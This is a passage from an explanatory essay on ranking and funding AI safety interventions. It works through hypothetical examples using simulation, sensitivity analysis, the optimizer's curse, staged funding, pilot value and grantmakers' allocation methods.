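About half of that mean comes from the 2.3% of cases in which the quantity is above 55. A small simulation might contain hardly any of these cases. It is also hard to check from experience whether they are that common, so the mean is only as reliable as the guess about the tail.

Success probability, uptake and effectiveness can't exceed 1, which limits how far the mean can exceed the median. For a success probability with a median of 0.01 and the same spread, the lognormal formula gives a mean of 0.074. Replacing every value above 1 with 1 lowers the mean to 0.056. That is still more than five times the median, so a funder who uses the median would considerably underrate a long shot like C, the formal safety guarantee.

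The remedy is to average the ordinary values over the uncertainty and take the logarithm afterwards, if at all. This also makes possible harm harder to overlook. Zero and negative numbers have no logarithm, so a ranker who thinks only in points can't record that a project might do nothing or make things worse.

### Simulating the ranking

A simulation deals with all the uncertain components at once. For the four hypothetical interventions, an ordinary die is enough:

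1. Choose a low, a middle and a high value for each component.
2. Roll the die for each component. A roll of 1 or 2 means the low value, 3 or 4 the middle one, and 5 or 6 the high one.
3. Multiply the three components of each intervention.
4. Write down which intervention has the highest score, splitting the credit if there is a tie.
5. Repeat thousands of times, preferably on a computer.

These are the values. Each range is centred on the original estimate, so the average score doesn't change.

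| Intervention | Success probability | Uptake | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a new training method | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 |
| B: an evaluation standard | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.04, 0.12, 0.20 |
| C: a formal safety guarantee | 0.01, 0.05, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.10, 0.18 | 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 |
| D: an incident-reporting routine | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 |

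With three equally likely values for each component, we can also work out the exact shares that the simulation would approach:

| Intervention | Mean score | Lowest and highest score | Chance of being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.048 | 0.007 to 0.135 | 50% |
| B | 0.036 | 0.005 to 0.112 | 33% |
| C | 0.005 | 0.0002 to 0.016 | 0.2% |
| D | 0.024 | 0.007 to 0.048 | 16% |

A has only an even chance of being the best of the four. But we can be fairly sure that C isn't the best, unless the ranges are wrong.

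The chance of being best measures confidence, and ranking projects by it would be a mistake. Suppose one project always removes 3% of the risk, and another has a 40% chance of removing 10% and otherwise removes nothing. The first project is best 60% of the time, but the second removes more risk on average, at 4%.

The simulation above draws a separate random number for each component, so it assumes that the components are uncorrelated. To model stricter versions of an intervention being more effective but getting less uptake, we can use the same random number for uptake and effectiveness and reverse it for effectiveness, so that the highest uptake always comes with the lowest effectiveness. B's mean score then falls by 18%, to 0.030, while A's falls by 6%, to 0.045. A's score falls less because its uptake is not very uncertain.

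Some uncertainties affect several interventions at once, most clearly the date when dangerous AI systems arrive. A simulation should draw one arrival date per run and use it for all four interventions. Otherwise, A could get a late deadline and B an early one in the same run.

### Finding the number that decides the ranking

A simulation shows how uncertain the ranking is, but not which estimate causes the uncertainty. We can find that out by changing one estimate at a time.

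Halving A's success probability from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts its score to 0.024, slightly below D's 0.0243, and A drops from first to third. B overtakes A as soon as A's success probability falls below 0.15. Both 0.10 and 0.15 are within the range of 0.07 to 0.33 that came from the 20 similar projects, so the evidence for A's success doesn't settle whether A should rank first.

Halving A's uptake or effectiveness would have exactly the same effect on the score, because all three are multiplied. However, some of these changes are much more plausible than others. With the ranges from the simulation, and the other two components at their middle values, A's score varies like this:

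| Component of A | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.024 | 0.072 |
| Uptake (0.7 to 0.9) | 0.042 | 0.054 |
| Effectiveness (0.1 to 0.5) | 0.016 | 0.080 |

Further research on A's uptake would not be worthwhile here, because A ranks above B across the whole range of uptake estimates. A's effectiveness deserves the most attention.

We can also ask how much a rival's estimate would have to change for it to draw level with A:

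| Intervention | Success probability needed | Uptake needed | Effectiveness needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 (now 0.6) | 0.67 (now 0.5) | 0.16 (now 0.12) |
| C | 0.51 (now 0.05) | Impossible | Impossible |
| D | Impossible | Impossible | 0.059 (now 0.03) |

"Impossible" means that even a value of 1 wouldn't be enough. Anyone who thinks C should come first therefore has to argue either that the proof has about a 50% chance of success or that several of the other estimates are wrong at once. Changing one number at a time misses such combinations, so it's worth running the simulation as well.

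### Long chains and the multiple-stage fallacy

Small errors in probability estimates matter more when many of them are multiplied together. If a project needs six things to go right, the product is 0.26 when each has a 0.8 chance and 0.53 when each has a 0.9 chance. That difference doubles the project's score, but few people can reliably tell a 0.8 chance from a 0.9 chance.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of several stages usually gives misleading estimates. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* criticises a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him about a 50% chance at each, for an overall chance of roughly 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a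 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%.

Yudkowsky blames three errors for results like this. First, people forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier successes, or tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprising success changes our beliefs less than seeing one. Second, they treat optional steps as necessary. The wiki article *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates that the convention fight in Silver's last stage never took place. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so listing enough stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

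C shows how hard the conditional question is. Its uptake of 0.1 should assume that somebody has proved that an advanced AI system will stay within its limits. Researchers in that world would have to be far better at formal proofs than they are now, and the restrictions on the system might well be milder. An uptake of 0.3 could be more reasonable, which would triple C's score but still leave it last.

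The reluctance to give high probabilities is a particular problem when a reviewer splits some projects into more steps than others. Suppose a reviewer splits B's success into three steps and gives each a cautious 0.75. The product is 0.42 instead of 0.6, and B's score falls from 0.036 to 0.025, barely ahead of D. To match the original 0.6, the three steps would need to average 0.84.

The chain rule is a theorem, so errors in multiplying the probabilities of stages all come from the numbers or from the choice of links. Yudkowsky's recommendation never to reason this way therefore goes too far. One commenter on his post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time. Another worried more about people who are overconfident because their models are too simple.

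The opposite error is to leave out a necessary condition. In the GiveWell essay on sequence and cluster thinking, Karnofsky uses the example of economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson lists ten conditions and gives each a 50% to 80% chance, so the product lies between about 0.1% and 11%. If the chance of one condition were really 1 in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed a condition that unlikely, his estimate would be too high by several orders of magnitude.

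A's three-link chain could also be missing a link. If its effectiveness estimate comes from today's models, and there is only a 0.5 chance that the method works on much more capable ones, A's score halves and it is again third. Projects look worse when their chains have too many links and better when links are missing, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel. It helps to estimate the whole chain directly as well, for example from the share of similar projects that ever reduced a risk, and to look for the faulty link if the two estimates differ greatly.

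### The optimizer's curse

Even if every score is unbiased, the highest one is probably too high. A project usually comes first partly because it is good and partly because the ranker overestimated it. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It is closely related to the "winner's curse", in which the company that wins a contract with the lowest bid has often underestimated its costs.

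Their simplest example has three options, each worth exactly 0. The estimates are correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.

It shrinks when the options really do differ. The original paper made it shrink too quickly because of a mistake in a simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

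| Gap between the true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original figure for disappointment was 0.22, less than half the correct one.

When all the estimates are equally uncertain, the optimizer's curse makes the option with the highest estimate look too good, but choosing it is still sensible, as the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) explains. Decisions suffer when some estimates are much less reliable than others, because the unreliable ones are more likely to be far too high. *The optimizer's curse and wrong way reductions* raises this concern about AI safety research, whose value is much more uncertain than the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people.

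A blogger tested this with a simulation of 30 charities, half with well-measured effects and half speculative. The speculative charities were no better on average, but the errors in their estimates were four times as large. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time. Ignoring all the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall.

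Smith and Winkler's solution is to move each estimate towards what we would have expected before seeing it, which statisticians call shrinkage:

*adjusted score = α × estimate + (1 − α) × average for similar projects*

*α = 1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of the error ÷ standard deviation of the true values)²)*

If the error is small compared with the real differences between projects, α is close to 1 and the estimate barely moves. Suppose that projects like our four remove 0.02 of the risk on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02:

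| Intervention | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | α | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.048 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.0256 |
| B | 0.036 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.0280 |
| C | 0.00475 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0078 |
| D | 0.0243 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.0234 |

B moves ahead of A because A's estimate is high but unreliable. Subtracting the same amount from every score could make the winner's score more realistic, but it would leave the order unchanged.

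The inputs for shrinkage are hard to find. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies shrinkage to randomised tests of the kind many companies use to decide which changes to launch. A company that runs thousands of these tests can use them to estimate how much the true effects vary, but nobody has a similar record for AI safety projects. If the standard deviation of the true values were 0.04 instead of 0.02, A's adjusted score would be 0.034 and B's 0.033, and A would be first again.

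The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that both errors and true values follow a bell curve. A shared mistake, such as a baseline that is too high, doesn't change the ranking if it raises every estimate by the same amount. If a few projects are far better than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be genuine, so the formula would shrink it too much.

A ranker should also avoid making the same correction twice. If A's success probability comes from a base rate instead of its team's hopes, part of the shrinkage has already happened. Similarly, one charity evaluator multiplies the measured benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the evidence comes mostly from a single experiment. Applying the full formula to the reduced figure would penalise that weakness twice.

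### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Each of these corrections improves a single chain of estimates, but Karnofsky doubts that a funder should base a decision on such a chain alone. For final decisions, he prefers cluster thinking to sequence thinking. Sequence thinking means accepting whatever a single model implies, while cluster thinking limits the influence of any very uncertain perspective.

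His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker cuts the vaccine estimate by 50% twice, once for optimistic evidence and once for possible incompetence, leaving a quarter of it. The space estimate gets cuts of 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which leave 1/8,000 of it. Even after these cuts, the space charity wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high as the vaccine charity's. A cluster thinker counts that calculation as one point in favour of the space charity but chooses the vaccine charity, because it has the better organisation, more support from experts and a better record among similar charities.

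Karnofsky gives several reasons for expecting better decisions from cluster thinking. One missing or badly estimated link can't ruin the conclusion. Good forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let the most extreme one dominate. He also expects much of a donation's effect to come from things nobody thought of, and believes expert opinion and common-sense morality are often better guides to those than an explicit model. Finally, he asks us to imagine a drunk person who has an argument for jumping from a height. A firm limit on how much any strange argument can count would protect this person better than discounting the argument, because the same impaired mind would choose the discount.

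Yet Karnofsky also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking. It makes assumptions visible so that others can criticise them, and it can lead to ideas that conventional opinion would reject. Cluster thinkers often can't explain how they weighed their perspectives, and risk simply agreeing with everyone else. He therefore tries to use sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice.

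A cluster thinker might treat each test of the four interventions as a perspective. A has the highest product and the best chance of ranking first in the simulation, but B ranks first after shrinkage, and D ranks first if dangerous systems are likely to arrive in 2027. B ranks first or second in every test, which is a fair argument for choosing it. But the tests share most of their inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. If B's effectiveness is really 0.04, for example, every test overestimates its value.

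The distinction between sequence and cluster thinking has since come up in AI policy. After talking to people at an effective altruism conference, tlevin complained that many dismissed a particular policy or technical success as useless unless some harder goal was also achieved. tlevin thought the smaller success could matter a great deal even if the harder goal failed, and described this as cluster thinking. A critic replied that a sequence thinker could add that possibility to the model. tlevin agreed, but said that sequence thinkers tend to draw models with too few causal links and then wrongly conclude that some steps are necessary. The critic doubted there was evidence for this tendency, and objected that it had little to do with Karnofsky's original distinction.

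The critic is right about the definition, since leaving out a pathway is a mistake in a model and not a reason to abandon models. But the mistake can be expensive. Suppose a modest law has a 0.5 chance of passing. If a harder international agreement follows, which has a 0.1 chance, the law removes 30% of the risk by making the agreement enforceable. If no agreement follows, it still removes 5%:

*with the agreement: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.015*

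*without the agreement: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0225*

A ranker who assumes the law is useless without the agreement would score it at 0.015 instead of 0.0375 and miss more than half its value.

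## Using the scores to divide a funding budget

A, the new training method, removes the most risk of the four hypothetical interventions but would also cost the most. A funder with a limited budget has to consider what else the same money could fund.

### Benefit per extra dollar

The table below adds invented costs. (A's is $20 million here, not the $10 million of the earlier neglectedness example.)

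| Intervention | Share of risk removed | Cost | Share removed per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: an incident-reporting routine | 2.43% | $1 million | 2.43% |
| B: an evaluation standard | 3.60% | $4 million | 0.90% |
| C: a formal safety guarantee | 0.475% | $1 million | 0.475% |
| A: a new training method | 4.80% | $20 million | 0.24% |

A drops from first to last, and C, which had by far the lowest product, moves up to third. The funder can fund D, B and C for $6 million. Together they remove about 6.5% of the risk, which is more than A removes for $20 million.

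The argument for ranking this way is that a funder can move money between projects. If a dollar would do more good in one project than in another, moving it helps. When no further move helps, the last dollar given to each project does the same amount of good, and that return is the funder's bar. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) calls this approach "marginalist" and says the organisation has historically used it within causes and sometimes across them.

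The benefit has to include only the risk reduction that would not happen without the grant. If an industry group would probably write D's routine anyway, the grant removes only 0.39% of the risk, and the order becomes B, C, D, A. Counting reductions that would happen anyway matters more once we divide by cost, because the projects most likely to happen anyway are often cheap, which puts them at the top of the list.

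Funding projects in ranked order can also fail when they are large compared with the budget. With $25 million, a funder who pays for D, B and C has $19 million left, but A costs $20 million. Funding D, B and A instead removes 10.8% of the risk rather than 6.5%. A funder who makes hundreds of small grants can ignore this problem, but one with four candidates should compare the affordable combinations.

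### Diminishing returns and room for more funding

So far each intervention has been something to buy once. Suppose instead that B, C and D can each absorb a second payment, with diminishing returns:

| Purchase | Cost | Share of risk removed | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, first payment | $1 million | 2.43% | 2.43% |
| B, first payment | $4 million | 3.60% | 0.90% |
| C, first payment | $1 million | 0.475% | 0.475% |
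| D, second payment | $1 million | 0.35% | 0.35% |
| B, second payment | $4 million | 1.20% | 0.30% |
| A | $20 million | 4.80% | 0.24% |
| C, second payment | $1 million | 0.20% | 0.20% |

A funder with $11 million would buy the first five lines, and the bar would be 0.30% per $1 million. A project's room for more funding is the amount it can use before its returns fall below the bar, so D has room for $2 million. D's average after both payments is 1.39% per $1 million, so it still looks like the best buy on the list, but a third million might achieve almost nothing. Past results usually give a project's average return, but the funder needs to know the return on the next dollar.

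How far to concentrate the money depends on how quickly returns diminish. If one field does twice as much good as another at any given level of spending and returns are logarithmic, the last dollar does equal good in both fields when the money is split 2 to 1. With square-root returns, the split is 4 to 1 because the better field's advantage is squared. If returns don't diminish, the better field gets everything.

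| Returns | Better field | Other field |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $20 million | $10 million |
| Square root | $24 million | $6 million |
| Linear | $30 million | $0 |

Returns also depend on the size and predictability of donations. A comment quoted in *Returns functions and funding gaps* argues that an organisation expecting a large sum can take more risks, while one that keeps receiving small, unexpected donations will probably spend each on the least cost-effective thing it does. The same total could therefore do more good as one promised grant than as several unexpected ones, which is one reason for small donors to pool their money. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes a fund that collected $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each.

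### Paying for a project in stages

Dividing A's benefit by $20 million assumes that the funder pays the whole amount whatever happens. But if the research fails, nobody needs to spend money on getting developers to adopt it.

Companies have a standard way to value this kind of project, called expected commercial value. In its two-stage form, a company first pays for research and then, only if the research works, for a launch:

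*value = (payoff × chance of commercial success − launch cost) × chance of technical success − research cost*

Take a payoff of 100, a 0.5 chance of commercial success, a 0.3 chance of technical success, a launch cost of 20 and a research cost of 5:

*paying in stages: (100 × 0.5 − 20) × 0.3 − 5 = +4*

*committing everything at the start: 100 × 0.5 × 0.3 − 20 − 5 = −10*

The difference of 14 is the launch cost of 20 multiplied by the 0.7 chance that the research fails and the company never has to pay it.

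Cooper (2013), in *Where Are All the Breakthrough New Products?*, works through a longer case with a possible payoff of $50 million and four stages:

| Stage | Cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary investigation | $0.3 million | 0.5 |
| Detailed investigation | $0.7 million | 0.6 |
| Development | $3 million | 0.7 |
| Commercialisation | $3 million | 0.7 |

The chance of getting through all four stages is only 0.147. If the full $7 million is counted as spent at the start, the project is worth $350,000, and a company would probably cancel it. Working backwards from the last stage gives a value of $5.2 million. The payoff and probabilities are the same in both calculations, but in the second the company expects to spend only about $2.2 million, because it will probably stop early. *Using Real Options Discipline for Highly Uncertain Technology Investments* (MacMillan, van Putten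 and colleagues) gives a starker example. A technology with a 5% chance of working costs 25 to develop and 200 to scale up, and pays 4,000. It is worth −25 if the company commits to both costs, and +165 if it can stop after development.

To use the formula for A, we need to express the benefit in money, which the funder's bar lets us do. At 0.30% per $1 million, removing 30% of the risk is worth $100 million. Suppose $8 million of A's cost is for research and $12 million is for helping developers adopt the method:

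*paying in stages: (100 × 0.8 − 12) × 0.2 − 8 = +$5.6 million*

*committing everything: 100 × 0.8 × 0.2 − 20 = −$4 million*

A now meets the threshold. Its expected cost is $8 million plus a 0.2 chance of another $12 million, or $10.4 million, so it removes 0.46% of the risk per $1 million, almost as much as C.

This works only if the funder stops funding a project once it fails. MacMillan and colleagues insist that managers must end failed projects "ruthlessly", and that the ordinary calculation should be used for any project that can't be ended cheaply. Stopping may be harder for a philanthropist who knows the team and has encouraged people to leave other jobs. If the funder would pay the second instalment after half of all failures, A's value falls from $5.6 million to $0.8 million. Instalments can also make a team cautious, for the reason given above, so the first one should be large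 enough for a proper attempt.

There is some evidence that companies use these methods, but less that they choose better projects as a result. *Valuation of R and D Projects Using Options Pricing and Decision Analysis* reports that Westinghouse tried a related method on 13 early-stage research projects and then applied it to its research centre's whole portfolio. The resulting choices can differ radically from those under the standard rule, but that doesn't show they are better. The probabilities are another weak point. Cooper (2023), in *Expected Commercial Value for New-Product Project Valuation When High Uncertainty Exists*, recommends group estimates and tables of success rates based on past products, but AI safety has no such tables.

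Cooper doesn't recommend much arithmetic at the first stage. Project teams at ITT Industries used to bring full financial projections, based largely on guesses, to the earliest reviews, and managers lost confidence in the bolder projects. The company switched to gentler, qualitative criteria for the first few decisions, since little money was at stake. Cooper cites a study in which managers rated scorecards as more effective than financial tools for early selection. The study reports only managers' opinions, and Cooper himself developed a well-known system of staged reviews, but the reasoning seems sound. Funders don't need a careful estimate of C's uptake before making a $50,000 grant to explore it.

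He also suggests reserving part of the budget for risky projects, so that they don't have to compete with small, predictable ones. This breaks the rule that the last dollar spent in each area should bring equal returns, but that rule assumes the funder can compare the returns. If the estimates for long-term research and for incident reporting have very different errors, the optimizer's curse will distort any single ranking of both. Separate budgets limit this distortion, but somebody has to set their shares by judgement.

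### What a pilot is worth

A funder who is unsure about a project can commit now, reject it, or pay to learn something first. *Real Options Analysis* sets out the same three choices for an oil company considering an investment. The value of information is how much learning something first improves the decision, on average.

Suppose A can't be split into stages, because most of the $20 million pays for computers at the start. At a bar of 0.30% per $1 million, A has to remove 6% of the risk to be worth funding. It would remove 1.6%, 4.8% or 8% at the simulation's three equally likely values for its effectiveness (0.10, 0.30 and 0.50). The average is 4.8%, which is below 6%, so the funder should turn A down.

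Now suppose a pilot could reveal the true effectiveness. The funder would go ahead only in the best case, where A beats the bar by 2 percentage points:

*value of a perfect pilot: ⅓ × (8% − 6%) = 0.67% of the risk, or about $2.2 million*

It can therefore be worth paying for a pilot of a project that isn't worth funding on present estimates.

Real pilots make mistakes. Suppose this one gives a promising result 80% of the time when the effectiveness is 0.50, and 20% of the time otherwise. The chance of a promising result is then 0.4. After seeing one, the funder should expect A to remove 6.4% of the risk, only just above the bar:

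*value of the imperfect pilot: 0.4 × (6.4% − 6%) = 0.16% of the risk, or about $530,000*

The errors reduce the value by three-quarters. A funder who offered $1 million for this pilot because project A is so important would be overpaying.

Information is worth nothing if no plausible result would change the decision. Even if its effectiveness is only 0.01, the bottom of the range, D removes 0.81% of the risk for $1 million, which is far above the bar. Testing D first would therefore only delay it, unless the test also improved the routine.

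Delay matters for A too. If waiting a year for the pilot lowered A's success probability from 0.2 to 0.15, A would remove only 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.50 = 6% of the risk even in the best case. That only matches the bar, so the pilot would be worthless. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts should therefore prefer pilots that take weeks.

### Research and adoption as complements

Research on safety methods and efforts to persuade developers to adopt them make each other more valuable. Comparing projects one at a time leaves this out, because it treats each project's value as independent of the others.

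*When causes multiply* borrows a formula that economists use for labour and capital:

*outcome = k × (research spending)^a × (adoption spending)^b*

The exponents are elasticities. If *a* is 0.6, a 1% increase in research spending improves the outcome by about 0.6%. The next dollar of research adds *a* × outcome ÷ research spending, and the next dollar for adoption adds *b* × outcome ÷ adoption spending. The best split makes these equal:

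*research spending ÷ adoption spending = a ÷ b*

With elasticities of 0.6 and 0.2 and a budget of $20 million, research should get $15 million and adoption $5 million.

| Research | Adoption | Outcome compared with the best split |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million | $5 million | 100% |
| $10 million | $10 million | 90% |
| $19 million | $1 million | 84% |
| $20 million | $0 | 0% |

The exact ratio matters surprisingly little. Equal shares lose only a tenth of the benefit, so a funder with rough guesses about the elasticities can still do well. The serious mistake is to leave one of the two with almost nothing. (The zero in the last row is too harsh for real safety research, because some developers would adopt a good method without any persuasion.)

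The main objection is that one funder rarely controls the totals. Suppose others already spend $900 million on research and $100 million on adoption. The best ratio of research to adoption spending is 3 to 1, but the actual ratio is 9 to 1, so the next dollar does three times as much good in adoption as in research. A funder with $20 million should therefore put all of it into adoption. The first $200 million of new money should go there, and funders should begin to split their money only after that.

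*When causes multiply* concedes that the exercise will often just identify a single priority. A commenter supported this point by comparing extinction risk with charity for the poor. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement, but it would raise the value of saving a life today by only about 1%, because civilisation would be more likely to survive to benefit. The commenter argued that this is too little to change how anyone divides their money. They thought diminishing returns within each cause mattered much more, and that the multiplication was useful mainly where a group controls both inputs, such as hiring new staff and supporting existing staff. The post's author agreed.

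The objection is weaker for the largest AI safety funder. A funder adding $1 billion to the field in the example should give $600 million to research and $400 million to adoption, which brings the totals to $1.5 billion and $500 million. The elasticities would be worth estimating for that funder.

### The Center for AI Safety's models of 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published models that estimated the benefit per dollar of programmes to bring people into AI safety research. These models are still among the most detailed public attempts to estimate this.

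The unit was the quality-adjusted research year. One unit is a year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The models multiplied seven terms for each year of a participant's career and added up the years:

*research time × type of researcher × ability × relevance of the topic × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI*

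A programme's cost-effectiveness is the difference between each participant's expected outcome with and without it, multiplied by the number of participants and divided by the cost. In the simplest example, a $100,000 programme makes 100 researchers' work slightly more relevant, by 0.01 each, for 60 years. That comes to 60 research years, or 600 per $1 million.

The results for real programmes and one direct grant, included for comparison, varied by a factor of about 6,000. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers the first three programmes below and the undergraduate stipends. The last three were aimed at professionals.

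| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (a rationality programme with some AI safety content) | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Machine learning safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
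| Prize for detecting hidden behaviour planted in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at the NeurIPS machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The social event's result is hard to believe because it implies that an evening costing about $15 per guest led each of them to do half a year of good safety research. When a reader questioned the figures, the modellers explained that they had asked people with experience of the programmes what participants worked on before and afterwards. They had no comparison group. They had already warned that their numbers were a starting point for discussion, and that two plausible views about how the programmes changed people's research could give results that differed by a factor of more than 1,000.

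Several inputs were value judgements. One professor counted as much as ten scientists or 100 engineers. The Center could rate a topic as ten or 100 times as relevant as adversarial robustness. A hypothetical prize on a topic the Center considered more important scored 9,900 per $1 million, about 25 times as much as the real prize, mostly because of the relevance rating.

The discount for time can reverse the order of student and professional programmes. The models treated research as losing 20% of its value each year, so one year of research today was worth about six years of research done eight years later, roughly when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD. Someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later researchers will have better models to study, would value that future work about 26 times as highly as the models did.

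A funder couldn't use even a perfect version to decide how to spend the next $1 million. Nobody can spend that much on the social event, and the modellers noted that it would expand less well than the workshop. The unit also counts only research, so it leaves out the work of lobbyists and officials. It doesn't include the chance that the research succeeds, that developers adopt it or that it works, so we can't use it to compare a student course with B.

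Other people have used the same unit. In the comments on *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, a rough calculation gave 333 research years per $1 million for that training programme, assuming that each new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes ten adjusted years. If dangerous systems arrive in two years, each researcher can contribute at most two years, and the figure falls to 67 or less.

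### How AI safety funders choose

Funders have far more money in 2026 than they had when the Center built its models. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from this year. The largest in AI safety was $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than the $157 million the funder's technical safety team gave in 2025 across more than 200 grants.

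A directory of AI safety funders estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give about $250 million to the field in 2026 and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic about $100 million. The listed estimates total nearly $1.8 billion, with some double counting, and Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half. Many funds are much smaller. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports just over $1 million in grants from its catastrophic risks fund in six months.

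The number of people who can decide where this money goes has not kept up. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time, which works out at roughly $30 million to $60 million per person this year. While there, the grantmaker regularly saw promising proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them.

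When staff time runs out before the money does, benefit per dollar is the wrong way to rank. If every grant takes the same time to investigate, the funder should choose the grants that achieve most beyond what the same money would achieve elsewhere:

| Bar per $1 million | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | −1.2% | 2.4% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.10% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| 0 (money has no other use) | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

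As more money becomes available, the bar for funding falls, and A rises from last to second, then to first. This probably explains much of why Coefficient Giving now prefers bigger grants. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator.

One critic doubted that staff time was the real limit on grantmaking, and named five organisations that could each use another $10 million well. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that an organisation the funder likes can still be short of money because it wants donors other than Coefficient Giving, its next project is good but below the bar, or nobody has had time to reassess it since its last grant. Only the last reason is a shortage of staff, so a funding gap is weak evidence that more money would do much good there.

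The 2025 letter also describes a move away from comparing marginal dollars. Many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above its bar, but only because its staff had first recruited a founder or helped create the organisation. A ranking of existing proposals can't include those opportunities. The letter also warns against the opposite mistake, where a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees like subcontractors. The bar lets a funder support a good project that doesn't fit its own strategy.

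Neither the letter nor the later statement gives a success probability, uptake or effectiveness for any AI grant. The letter mentions that staff use AI tools for cost-effectiveness calculations, so some estimates exist internally. Outsiders can see the grant amounts and some of the reasons for them, but can't check whether a $160 million grant was a better use of money than the alternatives.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly for the investor Jaan Tallinn, publishes a more explicit method. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each evaluator draws a curve for every application, showing the value of each additional dollar. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each evaluator. A computer then hands out the money in small amounts, each time to whatever is worth most at that point.

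Suppose an evaluator values the first dollar to one group at 10, falling steadily to 0 at $500,000, and the first dollar to another at 5, falling steadily to 0 at $1 million. With $500,000 to give, the first $250,000 goes to the first group, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 5. Of the remaining $250,000, the first group gets $50,000 and the second gets $200,000. The next dollar is then worth 4 to either group, so the method equalises marginal returns, as the theory recommends.

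The curves come from judgement, and the judgements can differ a lot. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million in total, including $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One panel of evaluators contributed $1,561,000 of the institute's funding, another $46,000 and a third nothing. Some of that gap may be because an organisation needs less from the other panels once one has funded it, but Tallinn's choice of whom to trust clearly matters a great deal.

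Evaluators also have little time for each application. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), by a four-time evaluator, reports more than 200 applications in the 2026 round and an official allowance of 30 hours per evaluator, or about nine minutes per application. The evaluator spent considerably longer and still felt that the process was breaking down. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round, uses the same curves but lets evaluators skip applications outside their field.

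Nine minutes per project may be enough to reject the weakest applications, but it isn't enough to estimate three components and a counterfactual. Rejecting the weakest quickly would leave more of the 30 hours for the few applications where a careful estimate could change the grant.

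## Using the scores to choose which safety measures to deploy

A developer choosing safeguards for its own models decides whether to adopt them, while a funder has to guess whether developers will. Most of the measures the developer considers already exist, so their success probability is close to 1.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose all four hypothetical interventions had succeeded and one developer could apply each to everything it does. They would then differ only in effectiveness, so C (the formal safety guarantee) would move from last place to first. It would remove 95% of that developer's risk, compared with 30% for A (the new training method), 12% for B (the evaluation standard) and 3% for D (the incident-reporting routine).

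### From uptake to coverage

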